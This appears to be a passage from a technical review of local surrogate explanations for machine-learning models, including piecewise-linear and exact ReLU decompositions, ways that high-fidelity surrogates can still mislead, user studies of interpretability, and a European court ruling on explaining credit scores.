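On both datasets, OpenAPI's weights were closer to the true ones than any other query-based method's, and its accepted samples always came from the same piece as the image. It needed about 10 or 11 rounds of sampling for the networks and 6 to 9 for the trees. With 784 pixels, each round takes 785 new queries, so explaining a network's prediction for one image takes about 8,000 queries, which could be slow or expensive with a commercial API.

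The methods with a fixed sampling distance had the problem described above. At a distance of 0.0001, one of them always stayed within a single piece for the trees, but crossed a boundary for 0.5% of the network's Fashion-MNIST images and 1% of its digits. When Cong and colleagues reduced the distance to 10^-8, the errors in the weights grew again because the model's outputs for neighbouring inputs were so similar that rounding errors distorted the result. This distortion is worst when the model gives one class a probability very close to 1.

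Many APIs would make the problem worse by rounding. If the bank reported probabilities to four decimal places, rounding could change each value of f near (0.52, 0.5) by about 0.0002. The successful round in the table calculated each weight from two values of f at inputs only 0.005 apart, so rounding could make either weight wrong by almost 0.09. The four equations would also rarely agree exactly, so the analyst would have to accept a small mismatch, and the guarantee of exactness would no longer apply. If the API returned only "approve" or "reject", there would be no equations to solve.

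OpenAPI's formula holds at the accepted samples and, because each linear region is convex, at all points between them, unless the samples come from separate regions that happen to share a formula. It may not hold throughout the cube the samples were drawn from, because a region boundary can cut off a corner that no sample reached. The user can test the formula at any other input with one more query.

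### Surrogates with bends and curves

Another response to non-linearity is to keep a larger neighbourhood and fit a more flexible surrogate. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* (ICML 2026) introduces PL-LIME, which gives each feature a piecewise linear effect anchored at the input. It shrinks these effects, some to zero, to keep the explanation short. This avoids LIME's separate feature selection step, which uses a different objective. In experiments on synthetic and real data, PL-LIME had higher local fidelity and stability than LIME.

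The simplest effect of this kind has one slope for increases in a feature and another for decreases. At (0.5, 0.5) in the example network, raising x1 alone has a slope of 1 and lowering it has a slope of 0. For x2 the slopes are 2 and 1. These four numbers are correct and much more informative than LIME's single weights. But if x1 rises by 0.1 and x2 falls by 0.1, the separate effects cancel and the surrogate predicts no change, while the network's output falls by 0.2. No surrogate that adds up a separate effect for each feature can match the network here, because the network's boundaries depend on both features together.

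The spline surrogate in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* can include terms that combine features. LIME draws samples from the whole feature space and gives distant ones less weight, whereas this method draws them from a ball around the input. An earlier method, LEMON, also samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate, so comparing against it can separate the improvement due to sampling from the improvement due to the spline. The table shows the typical gap (RMSE) between the surrogate's predicted probabilities and those of a neural network.

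| Data | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | Splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| Wine | 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |
| Diabetes | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Diabetes | 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| Diabetes | 4.0 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.185 |

Averaged over five datasets and three kinds of black box, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and the spline surrogate's was 65% lower. LEMON's surrogate is linear, like LIME's, so most of the improvement came from better sampling. Some of LIME's errors are also too large to attribute to linearity. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5 on a probability, but LIME's error reached 0.811 on the wine data, where LEMON's was 0.339.

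A spline surrogate can show the user at what value of a feature the slope changes, because each bend has a location. But this method combines the coefficients of all the terms that involve a feature into one score, which omits the locations of the bends and can let slopes with opposite signs cancel.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses a small decision tree as the local surrogate, then replaces its sharp splits with gradual ones. The paper reports consistently higher fidelity than LIME's usual surrogates on several tabular datasets. Gradual splits can follow a smooth model more closely, but they do not mark exactly where one rule stops and the next begins.

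They also distinguish between two kinds of consistency. Stability is how similar the explanations are when the analyst repeats the sampling for the same input. Regularity is how similar they are for neighbouring inputs. High stability is always desirable, but high regularity is not, because accurate explanations have to change from one linear piece to the next.

### Explaining the nearest decision boundary

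A rejected applicant may care less about the local slope than about what would change the bank's decision. In the running example, the bank approves applicants when f exceeds 0.55. The applicant at (0.2, 0.4) is in the flat piece, so the exact local weights are both zero. These weights are correct, but the applicant can't learn from them what to change.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead fits the surrogate to the nearest part of the decision boundary. It takes points around the input and alters each one slightly until its label changes, then alters the result until the label changes back. This produces pairs of points just either side of the boundary, and a linear classifier trained on them approximates it. For the rejected applicant, the nearest part is the line x1 + x2 = 1.025, about 0.3 away, so the explanation would give both features equal positive weights.

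Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE with LIME and three LIME variants on 18 combinations of six tabular datasets and three types of neural network. ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 combinations and the best stability in 12. Some of their techniques for finding the pairs follow the model's gradient, which an outsider with only an API cannot read directly. Those techniques would also fail for the applicant at (0.2, 0.4), because the gradient there is zero and does not point towards the boundary.

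A linear surrogate still describes only one part of the boundary, and an input can have several boundaries nearby. In *EXPLORE*, Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner (2024) reconstruct all the boundaries within a chosen neighbourhood. For a ReLU network, their method finds every linear piece in the neighbourhood and calculates where the top two scores are equal within each piece. This requires the network's weights, so it is an alternative to querying the model.

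They compared EXPLORE with LIME and ROLEX, a newer surrogate method, on three datasets. The scores below are the share of nearby samples for which the explanation and the network give the same label, averaged over test cases near a decision boundary.

| Data | Classes | LIME | ROLEX | EXPLORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health of a fetus | 3 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Outcome of a loan | 6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
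| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 8 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

EXPLORE scores perfectly by design, because it computes the same function as the network within the neighbourhood. LIME's explanations hardly changed between similar inputs. On the fetal data, about 0.2% of the labels they assigned differed, compared with 13% for ROLEX. Yet LIME was much less faithful than ROLEX on those data, so a stable explanation is not necessarily a faithful one.

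Heinrich and colleagues use the exact boundaries to show how easily a prediction could change. The network classified one fetus, whose baseline heart rate was 135, as "suspect." The classification would change if this rate fell by 0.4 or rose by 9.9. A single weight for heart rate could not convey this difference. They also report the distance to the nearest boundary across all features at once, which was 0.30 here. This distance is harder to interpret because it combines heart rate with features in other units and would change if the units did.

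### Where each explanation stops holding

In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini explain a network with a list of linear formulas, each given with the exact set of inputs for which it is valid. The user chooses a region to analyse, such as all applicants within certain ranges of income and debt. Like Serra and colleagues' exact count of linear pieces, the method uses an optimisation program to find every activation pattern that occurs in the region. The method also requires the network's weights.

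One of their examples is Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streaming video from 25 inputs. They fixed 23 of the inputs at their average values and mapped the network's choices as the connection speed and the amount of stored video varied. On this map, the network went directly from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second and never chose the available setting of 1,200. The map covered every combination of the two varying inputs, so sampling could not have missed a region where the network chose 1,200, but it did not cover other values of the 23 fixed inputs.

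Dethise and Canini's method takes from seconds to a few minutes on their examples, but they say it does not scale to large models such as image classifiers. EXPLORE is similarly limited because its running time grows with the number of linear regions in the neighbourhood. The number of regions, which makes global explanations long, is therefore a problem for both methods, though a smaller domain usually contains fewer regions.

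| Method | Access needed | What the user learns about the explanation's limits |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | outputs | the kernel width and, if the analyst reports it, the fit on the samples |
| OpenAPI | precise probabilities | the size of the last neighbourhood, which the formula may not fully cover |
| PL-LIME | outputs | how a feature's effect bends, but no outer limit |
| Spline surrogate | outputs | the radius of the sampling ball and the average error inside it |
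| ABLE | outputs, and gradients for some versions | which part of the decision boundary the surrogate approximates |
| EXPLORE | weights | every decision boundary in the chosen neighbourhood |
| Dethise and Canini | weights | the exact region for each formula |

The first five methods cannot guarantee a limit on the error at inputs they have not sampled. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that analysts at least state how they defined the neighbourhood, report how well the surrogate fits and check whether the result changes when they repeat the sampling.

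*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates surrogates that agree with the model on a finite set of inputs from those that must agree on every input in a domain of interest. The domain can be a small region, so an explanation can be both local and complete. EXPLORE and the method of Dethise and Canini produce such explanations for small ReLU networks. An analyst with only query access to an arbitrary black box could not prove that an explanation is complete.

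Local methods avoid describing billions of pieces by giving up completeness over the whole domain. As a result, they cannot settle questions about all inputs, such as the auditor's question of whether a higher income ever counts against an applicant. Exact formulas for 10,000 applicants could reveal such a case, but if they did not, one might still exist elsewhere in the domain.

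## How a surrogate can match the outputs and still mislead

Analysts usually judge a surrogate by how closely its outputs match the black box's, but people read its weights as the explanation. A close match does not guarantee correct weights. Bilodeau and colleagues found a similar problem with feature scores, which can add up to the right total without showing whether the output rises or falls. A surrogate can also match the black box on all the available data while relying on different features.

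### Close outputs, wrong slopes

Suppose a black box ignores its input x and always outputs 0, while a surrogate's output zigzags between -0.01 and 0.01, repeating every 0.004 units of x. The surrogate's output is never more than 0.01 from the black box's, so it meets Dong and colleagues' definition of completeness for any δ above 0.01. But each rise or fall of 0.02 happens over only 0.002 units of x, so the slope alternates between 10 and -10. A user who read a weight of 10 would expect an increase of 0.1 in x to raise the black box's output by 1, but the output would stay at 0.

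That surrogate is contrived, but a sensible fit can also have inaccurate slopes. Fitting x² between 0 and 1 with four linear pieces of equal width keeps the output error below 0.008. On the first piece, the surrogate's slope is 0.25, while the slope of x² rises from 0 to 0.5. The surrogate's slope is off by up to 0.25 on every piece. Doubling the number of pieces divides the output error by four but only halves the slope error, so getting every slope within 0.01 takes 100 pieces.

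Errors of this size can reverse a weight's sign. If we cut (x - 0.4)² in the same way, the piece from 0.25 to 0.5 has a slope of -0.05, although the function rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

### Conditions that keep the slopes accurate

With one input, the slope error depends on the width of the pieces and on how quickly the black box's slope changes. Suppose the surrogate is linear on a stretch of width w, the outputs differ by at most δ, and the black box's slope changes by at most M per unit of x. Then everywhere on that stretch

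slope error ≤ 2δ/w + M·w/2.

The first term accounts for the surrogate possibly being δ too low at one end and δ too high at the other. The second accounts for the possible difference between the black box's slope at one point and its average slope over the stretch. For the zigzag, δ is 0.01, w is 0.002 and M is 0, which gives a limit of 10. For x² in four pieces, M is 2 and w can be any value up to the width of a piece. Setting w to 0.125 gives the smallest limit, 0.25. Both limits equal the actual errors.

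Bounded curvature in the black box is therefore not enough, since the zigzag approximates a function with no curvature. The pieces also need a minimum width. (If the surrogate were smooth too, limiting the curvature of both functions would be enough, but a piecewise linear surrogate changes slope abruptly at every kink.)

With more inputs, the shape of the pieces also matters. For example, the function x1² does not depend on x2. On the thin triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.001), the linear formula that matches the function at all three corners is 0.2·x1 - 10·x2. Its output stays within 0.01 of the function's inside the triangle, but it gives x2 a weight of -10. The same problem arises in the finite element method, which engineers use to approximate the solutions of equations on a mesh of small pieces. According to *Error Estimation for Finite Element Solutions on Meshes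 That Contain Thin Elements* (2024), the standard error estimates hold if every angle in a mesh of triangles stays below a fixed limit of less than 180 degrees. The triangle in this example has an angle of almost 179 degrees.

Another remedy is to fit the slopes directly. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) train a student network to match both the teacher's outputs and its slopes at each example. For a function of one input, it takes two examples from a linear piece to determine its formula from outputs alone, but one is enough if it includes the slope. When they distilled networks that play Atari games, students trained this way imitated their teachers more closely than students trained on outputs alone, especially when training data were scarce, though the difference was small for Pong.

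Training a surrogate to match the teacher's slopes as well as its outputs still doesn't guarantee a match between the training examples. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that for any finite set of points, some ReLU network has exactly the required outputs and slopes at those points, even if the slopes come from an unrelated function. Someone who can only query the teacher also has to estimate its slopes from its outputs for nearby inputs.

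### Features that coincide in the data

Suppose x1 equals x2 for every customer in a bank's data. The formulas x1, x2 and 3·x1 - 2·x2 then give identical outputs for all customers in the data. For a new customer with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, they give 1, 0 and 3. If the black box computes x2, an analyst who fits a surrogate to the data could get any of the three formulas, and each would score perfectly on a fidelity test that uses the same data.

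*TISD* (2026), a paper on distilling language models, gives a more general result for models that are linear in a set of features. It calculates the range of predictions that students can make for a new input when they match the teacher exactly on the collected data and the size of their weights is limited. In the bank example, a linear formula without a constant matches the data whenever its two weights add up to 1. If the squares of the weights add up to at most 1, the output at (1, 0) can be anything from 0 to 1. At (2, 2), where the features are still equal, every such formula gives 2.

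Completeness over the domain excludes these mistaken surrogates if the domain includes inputs where x1 and x2 differ. An analyst can also query the black box at such inputs, as GLEAMS does when it samples the whole box of possible values. If x1 and x2 record the same quantity, they will never differ, and it hardly matters which one the surrogate uses. But if x2 is a customer's sex and x1 is an occupation that only women in the data happen to have, the analyst needs the unseen combinations to find out whether the bank treats men and women in that occupation differently.

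Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, tested a similar situation with photographs of land birds and water birds. In the training images, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. The teacher had been trained to use the bird and ignore the background, but its students learned only from images in which either the bird or the background was enough to identify the class.

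On the unseen combinations, four students trained to match the teacher's outputs agreed with it on 55.5% to 59.0% of images, where random guessing would give about 50%. They identified the type of bird correctly in 20.5% to 27.5% of images, so they must have relied mostly on the background. Agreement was higher than accuracy because the teacher also made many mistakes on these images. When the students also had to match heat maps of the areas that influenced the teacher, agreement rose to between 64.4% and 68.7%. The heat maps provided some of the missing information, but the students still disagreed with the teacher on about a third of the images.

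### What fidelity leaves out

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss what makes the black box accurate. Eshbaugh studies this with a linearity score, the R² between a network's outputs and those of the best-fitting linear surrogate. The experiments compare the network and this surrogate with a baseline linear model trained directly on the real outcomes.

For medical insurance costs, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs (a linearity score of 0.92). Measured against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the baseline linear model 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67, so the surrogate had none of the network's advantage over the baseline.

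No linear formula can predict the outcomes in the fitting data better than the best linear model, so the network's whole advantage over that model must lie in the 8% that the surrogate misses. The surrogate's score of 0.67 is harder to explain. If the linear fits and the scores all used the same data, these figures would imply that adding a linear formula to the network's output could raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training would normally achieve such an easy improvement, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 may be due more to differences between the fitting and test data than to the network's non-linearity.

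On an artificial curve, x·sin(x) with added noise, the network's R² was 0.98, while the baseline and the surrogate both scored about zero. The linearity score was also about zero, so in this case a user could have seen from the low fidelity that the surrogate was unreliable.

In a third experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it on the lowest and highest 10% too. The errors below are RMSE against actual prices.

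| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate's fidelity to the network was almost the same at middle and high incomes, but the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network at middle incomes and more accurately at high incomes. Fidelity therefore did not reveal that the network had become unreliable at high incomes. Eshbaugh tested only single linear formulas, and a surrogate with several pieces could capture some of the accuracy the network gains from being non-linear.

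Two models can also match more closely in their answers than in how those answers depend on the prompt. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked in *Surrogate Fidelity* whether researchers can study an open language model in place of a closed one. They gave eleven models yes/no questions, measured how strongly each favoured one answer, and then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt to see how that preference changed. For a typical pair, one model's preferences accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences in one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in those effects in the other.

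The higher figure is partly due to both models finding the right answer. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the share was 66% over all questions, but 42% and 35% when the questions were split into two groups by correct answer. When both models answered correctly, the gap between the two kinds of agreement could reverse. None of these models was a surrogate fitted to another, so the results do not show how well a purpose-built surrogate would do.

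### Accurate explanations and misplaced trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether high-fidelity explanations can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. In a first survey, 47 law students chose race and gender as the main features such a model should not use, and previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court as the main ones it should. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and failures to appear.

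This model was itself a readable set of rules, so the researchers could measure how many participants trusted it when they knew how it worked. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, also written as rules, chosen at random. They then answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
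|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The fidelity figures are too close to explain the differences in trust. In their written reasons, participants mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared. They had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but it evidently did not help much. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are imprecise, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

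An explanation can omit race and still have high fidelity if other features, such as a postcode, carry similar information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead, using a case like the bank example. The model uses only x2, the explanation uses only x1, and x1 always equals x2 in the data. A check over the whole domain would expose the difference between a model that uses race and an explanation that omits it, because changing only a defendant's race could change the model's prediction but not the explanation's.

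The other six students could explore several explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how well the approach works. The owner of a biased model may also be able to hide its bias from LIME and SHAP, as Sudjianto and colleagues point out.

### What exact decomposition solves

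Splitting a ReLU network into its exact linear pieces avoids the slope problem, because the weights in each piece's formula are the network's slopes. It also prevents the analyst from mistaking x1 for x2, since the formulas match the network even where the two features differ. If the bail model had been a ReLU network, its exact formulas would have included the weights on race and gender.

Correct slopes can still be a poor guide to larger changes. If the network zigzags, a weight of 10 may be accurate but hold only for changes smaller than 0.002. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, attribute the noisy slopes of image networks to sharp transitions that ReLU units create. Methods such as SmoothGrad produce a clearer picture, but it describes a smoother function than the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call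 this difference the "explanation gap". They reduced the noise in the network itself by training with a smoothed version of ReLU. This requires retraining, and the smoothed network is no longer piecewise linear.

The training data may also only weakly constrain the weights in a small piece, as in the credit network of Sudjianto and colleagues. If two features always coincide in the training data, the network could rely on either one without losing accuracy on those data. The exact weights show which feature this network uses, but another network trained on the same data might use the other.

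Even when the data determine the weights, a feature can have a large weight without being related to the outcome. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), x1 is a signal plus some noise and x2 is the noise alone. The formula x1 - x2 recovers the signal exactly, so both features get weights of the same size, although x2 alone contains no information about the signal. Similarly, subtracting the weight of people's clothes from their clothed weight gives their body weight, but this doesn't mean that people in heavier clothes are lighter. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that several popular attribution methods return the weights when the model is linear, so they have the same problem.

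Even when race has a weight of zero, a network can treat racial groups unequally by using postcodes as a substitute for race. A reader who only checks whether race appears in the formulas, as many participants in the bail study seem to have done, would approve such a network. To detect the problem, an auditor has to compare the network's decisions across racial groups, which requires data on people's race even if the network never uses it.

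## How much of an accurate explanation people can use

Designers of surrogates usually limit the number of pieces or weights to keep the explanation readable, but few check whether people can use it. Researchers test this with users by measuring, for example, how well people predict the model's output, whether they notice its mistakes and how far they follow its advice. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

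### Counts used in place of readability

Researchers often judge an explanation's readability by counting its regions, non-zero weights or decision-tree levels. These counts are easy to compute, and a training algorithm can minimise them, but they are useful only if they predict how well people will perform with the explanation.

In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort needed to understand plotted curves, each showing how one feature affects a prediction. Across 144 plots, the number of kinks, or points where the curve switches between rising and falling, accounted for 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. A graph of income tax has a new linear piece at every tax band, but it has no kinks because it never falls. For piecewise linear surrogates, reversals of direction may therefore affect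 the effort of reading a curve more than the number of pieces does. However, Kruschel and colleagues did not test whether people made more mistakes with the curves they rated as harder.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how well people could use written rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens. The aliens were imaginary so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to choose a recommendation, check one, or say whether its correctness would change if one fact about the alien were different. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, mainly those who had passed practice questions.

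Going from two rules to ten added about 8 or 9 seconds to each answer, a statistically significant effect in only one of the two settings. Going from one newly defined concept to five added about 24 seconds. The comparison is a little uneven, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip most of the rules. Neither change significantly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. In the experiment on length, the type of question had a larger effect than the number of rules. Participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to choose a recommendation, and they got more of them wrong.

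With a ten-piece surrogate, a reader who wants one prediction can similarly find the right piece and ignore the other nine, but an auditor who asks whether a higher income ever counts against an applicant has to read all ten. Lage and colleagues did not test questions like the auditor's.

### Weights and rules as global surrogates

In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim tested global surrogates of small neural networks on 340 people. The networks sorted wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features each. Participants saw a linear surrogate with three or six weights, a decision tree with two or three levels, or both kinds. They predicted the network's label for 40 cases, and in another 40 they tried to change one feature so that the label switched. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

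The number of weights and the depth of the tree made no significant difference. The kind of surrogate did, but which kind was better depended on the data and the task.

| Task | Data | Linear weights | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the label, explanation hidden | Wine | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Predict the label, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Switch the label | Wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

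Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees worked better for mushrooms partly because those data are less linear. Both surrogates agreed with the network on 90% of the test cases, so a person who applied either one perfectly would have scored 90% on prediction. Even with trees, participants scored 78.7%, about 11 points lower, so they lost about as much accuracy in using the surrogate as the surrogate lost by simplifying the network. It is uncertain how much the explanations themselves helped, because participants learned the network's answer after each prediction and could also learn from those examples, and no group went entirely without an explanation.

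Switching the label was harder, partly because success depended on the network's decision, so someone who read the surrogate correctly could still fail if its boundary differed from the network's. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of the participants' reasoning, which succeeded more often when it moved a feature well past the surrogate's boundary. They take this as a sign that the surrogate's boundaries differed substantially from the network's.

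### A test with two linear pieces

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tested a piecewise linear surrogate directly. Their black box was a random forest that predicts house prices from the number of bathrooms, living area, grade and age. The surrogate divides houses at a living area of 2,500 square feet and has one linear formula for each group. Some participants saw both formulas, while others saw the formula for smaller houses and a list of changes for larger ones. For example, each thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and $120,000 more than that to the price of a larger one. Bo and colleagues compared both versions with a single linear formula and with LIME.

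| Explanation | Average gap from the forest, all houses | Smaller houses | Larger houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear formula | $68,000 | $54,000 | $107,000 |
| Two separate formulas | $49,000 | $35,000 | $85,000 |
| One formula plus changes | $54,000 | $41,000 | $88,000 |
| LIME | $32,000 | $27,000 | $47,000 |

All 160 participants had passed a screening test that another 336 people failed. Each participant estimated the forest's prediction for 30 houses, first with the explanation hidden and then with the explanation and the surrogate's estimate in view. After each house, they saw the forest's actual prediction.

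When the explanation was hidden, people who had learned the single formula were off by $270,000 on average, compared with $173,000 for the other three groups. When it was visible, the errors were $145,000 and $66,000, respectively. LIME had the highest fidelity, but its weights change from house to house, which makes them hard to learn. For larger houses with the explanation hidden, people trained on either two-piece version were about $105,000 more accurate than those trained on LIME.

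Bo and colleagues expected a single formula to be the easiest to remember and apply, but people estimated the surrogate's output better when it had two. This is good evidence that a second formula can help. When the second formula was presented as a list of changes to the first, people took 47 seconds per house, compared with 56 for two separate formulas, and were about as accurate.

Fidelity explains only part of people's errors. Half of the houses in the experiment were from the larger group, so copying the single formula's estimate should have given an error of roughly $81,000. People who could see that estimate were still off by $145,000, perhaps because they had seen it miss so often that they adjusted it, and did so badly. When the explanation was hidden, people's errors were far larger than any surrogate's. Whether they could remember the formulas would probably matter more than an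 extra piece that brought the surrogate's estimates $10,000 closer to the forest's.

Bo and colleagues leave surrogates with more than two pieces to future work and warn that extra splits would give users more to learn. Their participants rated all four explanations about equally helpful despite the large differences in accuracy, so asking users which explanation they find helpful is a poor substitute for testing them.

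### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model's weights were an exact, one-piece explanation, so any difficulty in using them could not be due to low fidelity. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw the weights or did not. For ordinary apartments, the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions.

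In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at predicting its output. Those who saw eight weights did worst, worse even than people who saw none. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no such difference between people shown three weights and people shown six, but their participants only had to choose between two labels, which takes less arithmetic than estimating a price.

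Understanding the model better did not lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model strayed from its predictions as much as people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the predictions unchanged.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

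Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two causes. People who could predict the model well might have anchored on its inflated price, or the weights might have distracted them from the unusual combination of rooms. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned even though none of the 800 people had to predict the model's output, so anchoring on that prediction cannot be the whole cause. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the difference was no longer significant, which supports the idea that the weights had distracted people.

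The third experiment also measured how much people relied on the model by how far they moved their estimates towards its prediction. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved half the distance. The average fraction moved did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature model's weights and people who used the eight-feature model as a black box. Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations, however, changed people's trust in a model, mainly through which features they mentioned.

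These participants were pricing one apartment after another. The researchers instead used the same weights to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. An auditor with time to study a formula and invent test cases may therefore gain much more from it than someone who consults it during routine decisions.

### Soundness and completeness for users

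In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish an explanation's soundness, which is how truthfully each part describes the system, from its completeness, which is how much of the system it describes. They tested both with a music recommender that found artists through listeners with similar tastes and chose songs with 100 decision trees. They made explanations less sound by describing the choice of songs with a single tree, or with a tree that used only one feature, and less complete by leaving out items such as an overview of the whole process or the recommender's confidence in each song.

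This kind of completeness differs from agreement over the domain. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, a surrogate that gives the wrong output for some inputs lacks soundness. An explanation can be complete in their sense, covering every stage of a system, while describing each stage crudely.

The 17 participants were in four groups. Three of the four best scores for understanding came from the group whose explanations were highly sound and highly complete. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness, since people with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores, while those with complete but simplified ones had the second-highest average. However, the simplified explanations received the three lowest ratings for trust, and one participant could not understand why loudness kept appearing as the only reason for a song.

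Each group had only four or five people, so these results are only suggestive. They also don't show that users benefit from a surrogate that matches the model on every input, because Kulesza and colleagues varied something else. Every participant at some point assumed the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although all of them had a sheet listing its inputs. Readers of a surrogate might make the same mistake, even if its formulas are exact.

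### Features with and without a meaning

Apartment buyers already understand inputs such as the number of bathrooms, but many models have less familiar inputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) discusses whether the basic units of an explanation should be raw features or derived ones that mean something to the reader, such as "chair" for a collection of pixels. A weight on age is easy to interpret, unlike the cluttered pixel weights that OpenBox found in an ordinary network.

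Familiar features can have puzzling weights too. The eight-feature model in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments had a negative weight for the total number of rooms. This makes sense because, among apartments with the same floor area and the same numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, an extra room probably means smaller rooms. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants thought the weight was an error and so followed the model less closely.

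A surrogate for an image model can use a network's learned features instead of pixels, as REALM does. This may shorten the formula, but the reader then needs an explanation of each feature. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a user study of two learned features from a vision model, one that responds to leafless branches and one to bodies of water. Participants had to describe each feature and then predict how strongly it would respond to different parts of ten images. This took 25 minutes on average, which is one reason the researchers tested only two features. They excluded people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "an object part".

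Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slow readers down, so a formula with three learned features may take longer to understand than one with ten familiar features. The formula with learned features can also mislead readers if a feature's description is wrong, even when its weight is exact.

### A credit score before the Court of Justice

A similar conflict between detailed and readable explanations has come up in European law. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the information it sent her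 suggested that her credit standing was very good.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that CK should receive much more:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she had received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which a factor's value stays the same.

Together, these would almost fully describe the scoring function, including where its pieces begin and end. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the information.

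The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company does not meet its duty to explain if it only hands over "a complex mathematical formula" or describes every step in detail, because neither is "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". A complete list of linear pieces would presumably fail for the same reason.

The Court also ruled that a complex process does not excuse a company from explaining it. The explanation has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" and let the person understand which of their data the company used. The judgment sets no numerical standard for fidelity, but the words "actually applied" suggest that a short surrogate would not be enough if its output differed from the model's in the person's own case. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was short and clear, but it did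 not account for the refusal, and the Court held that the company must explain how it had reached the actual result.

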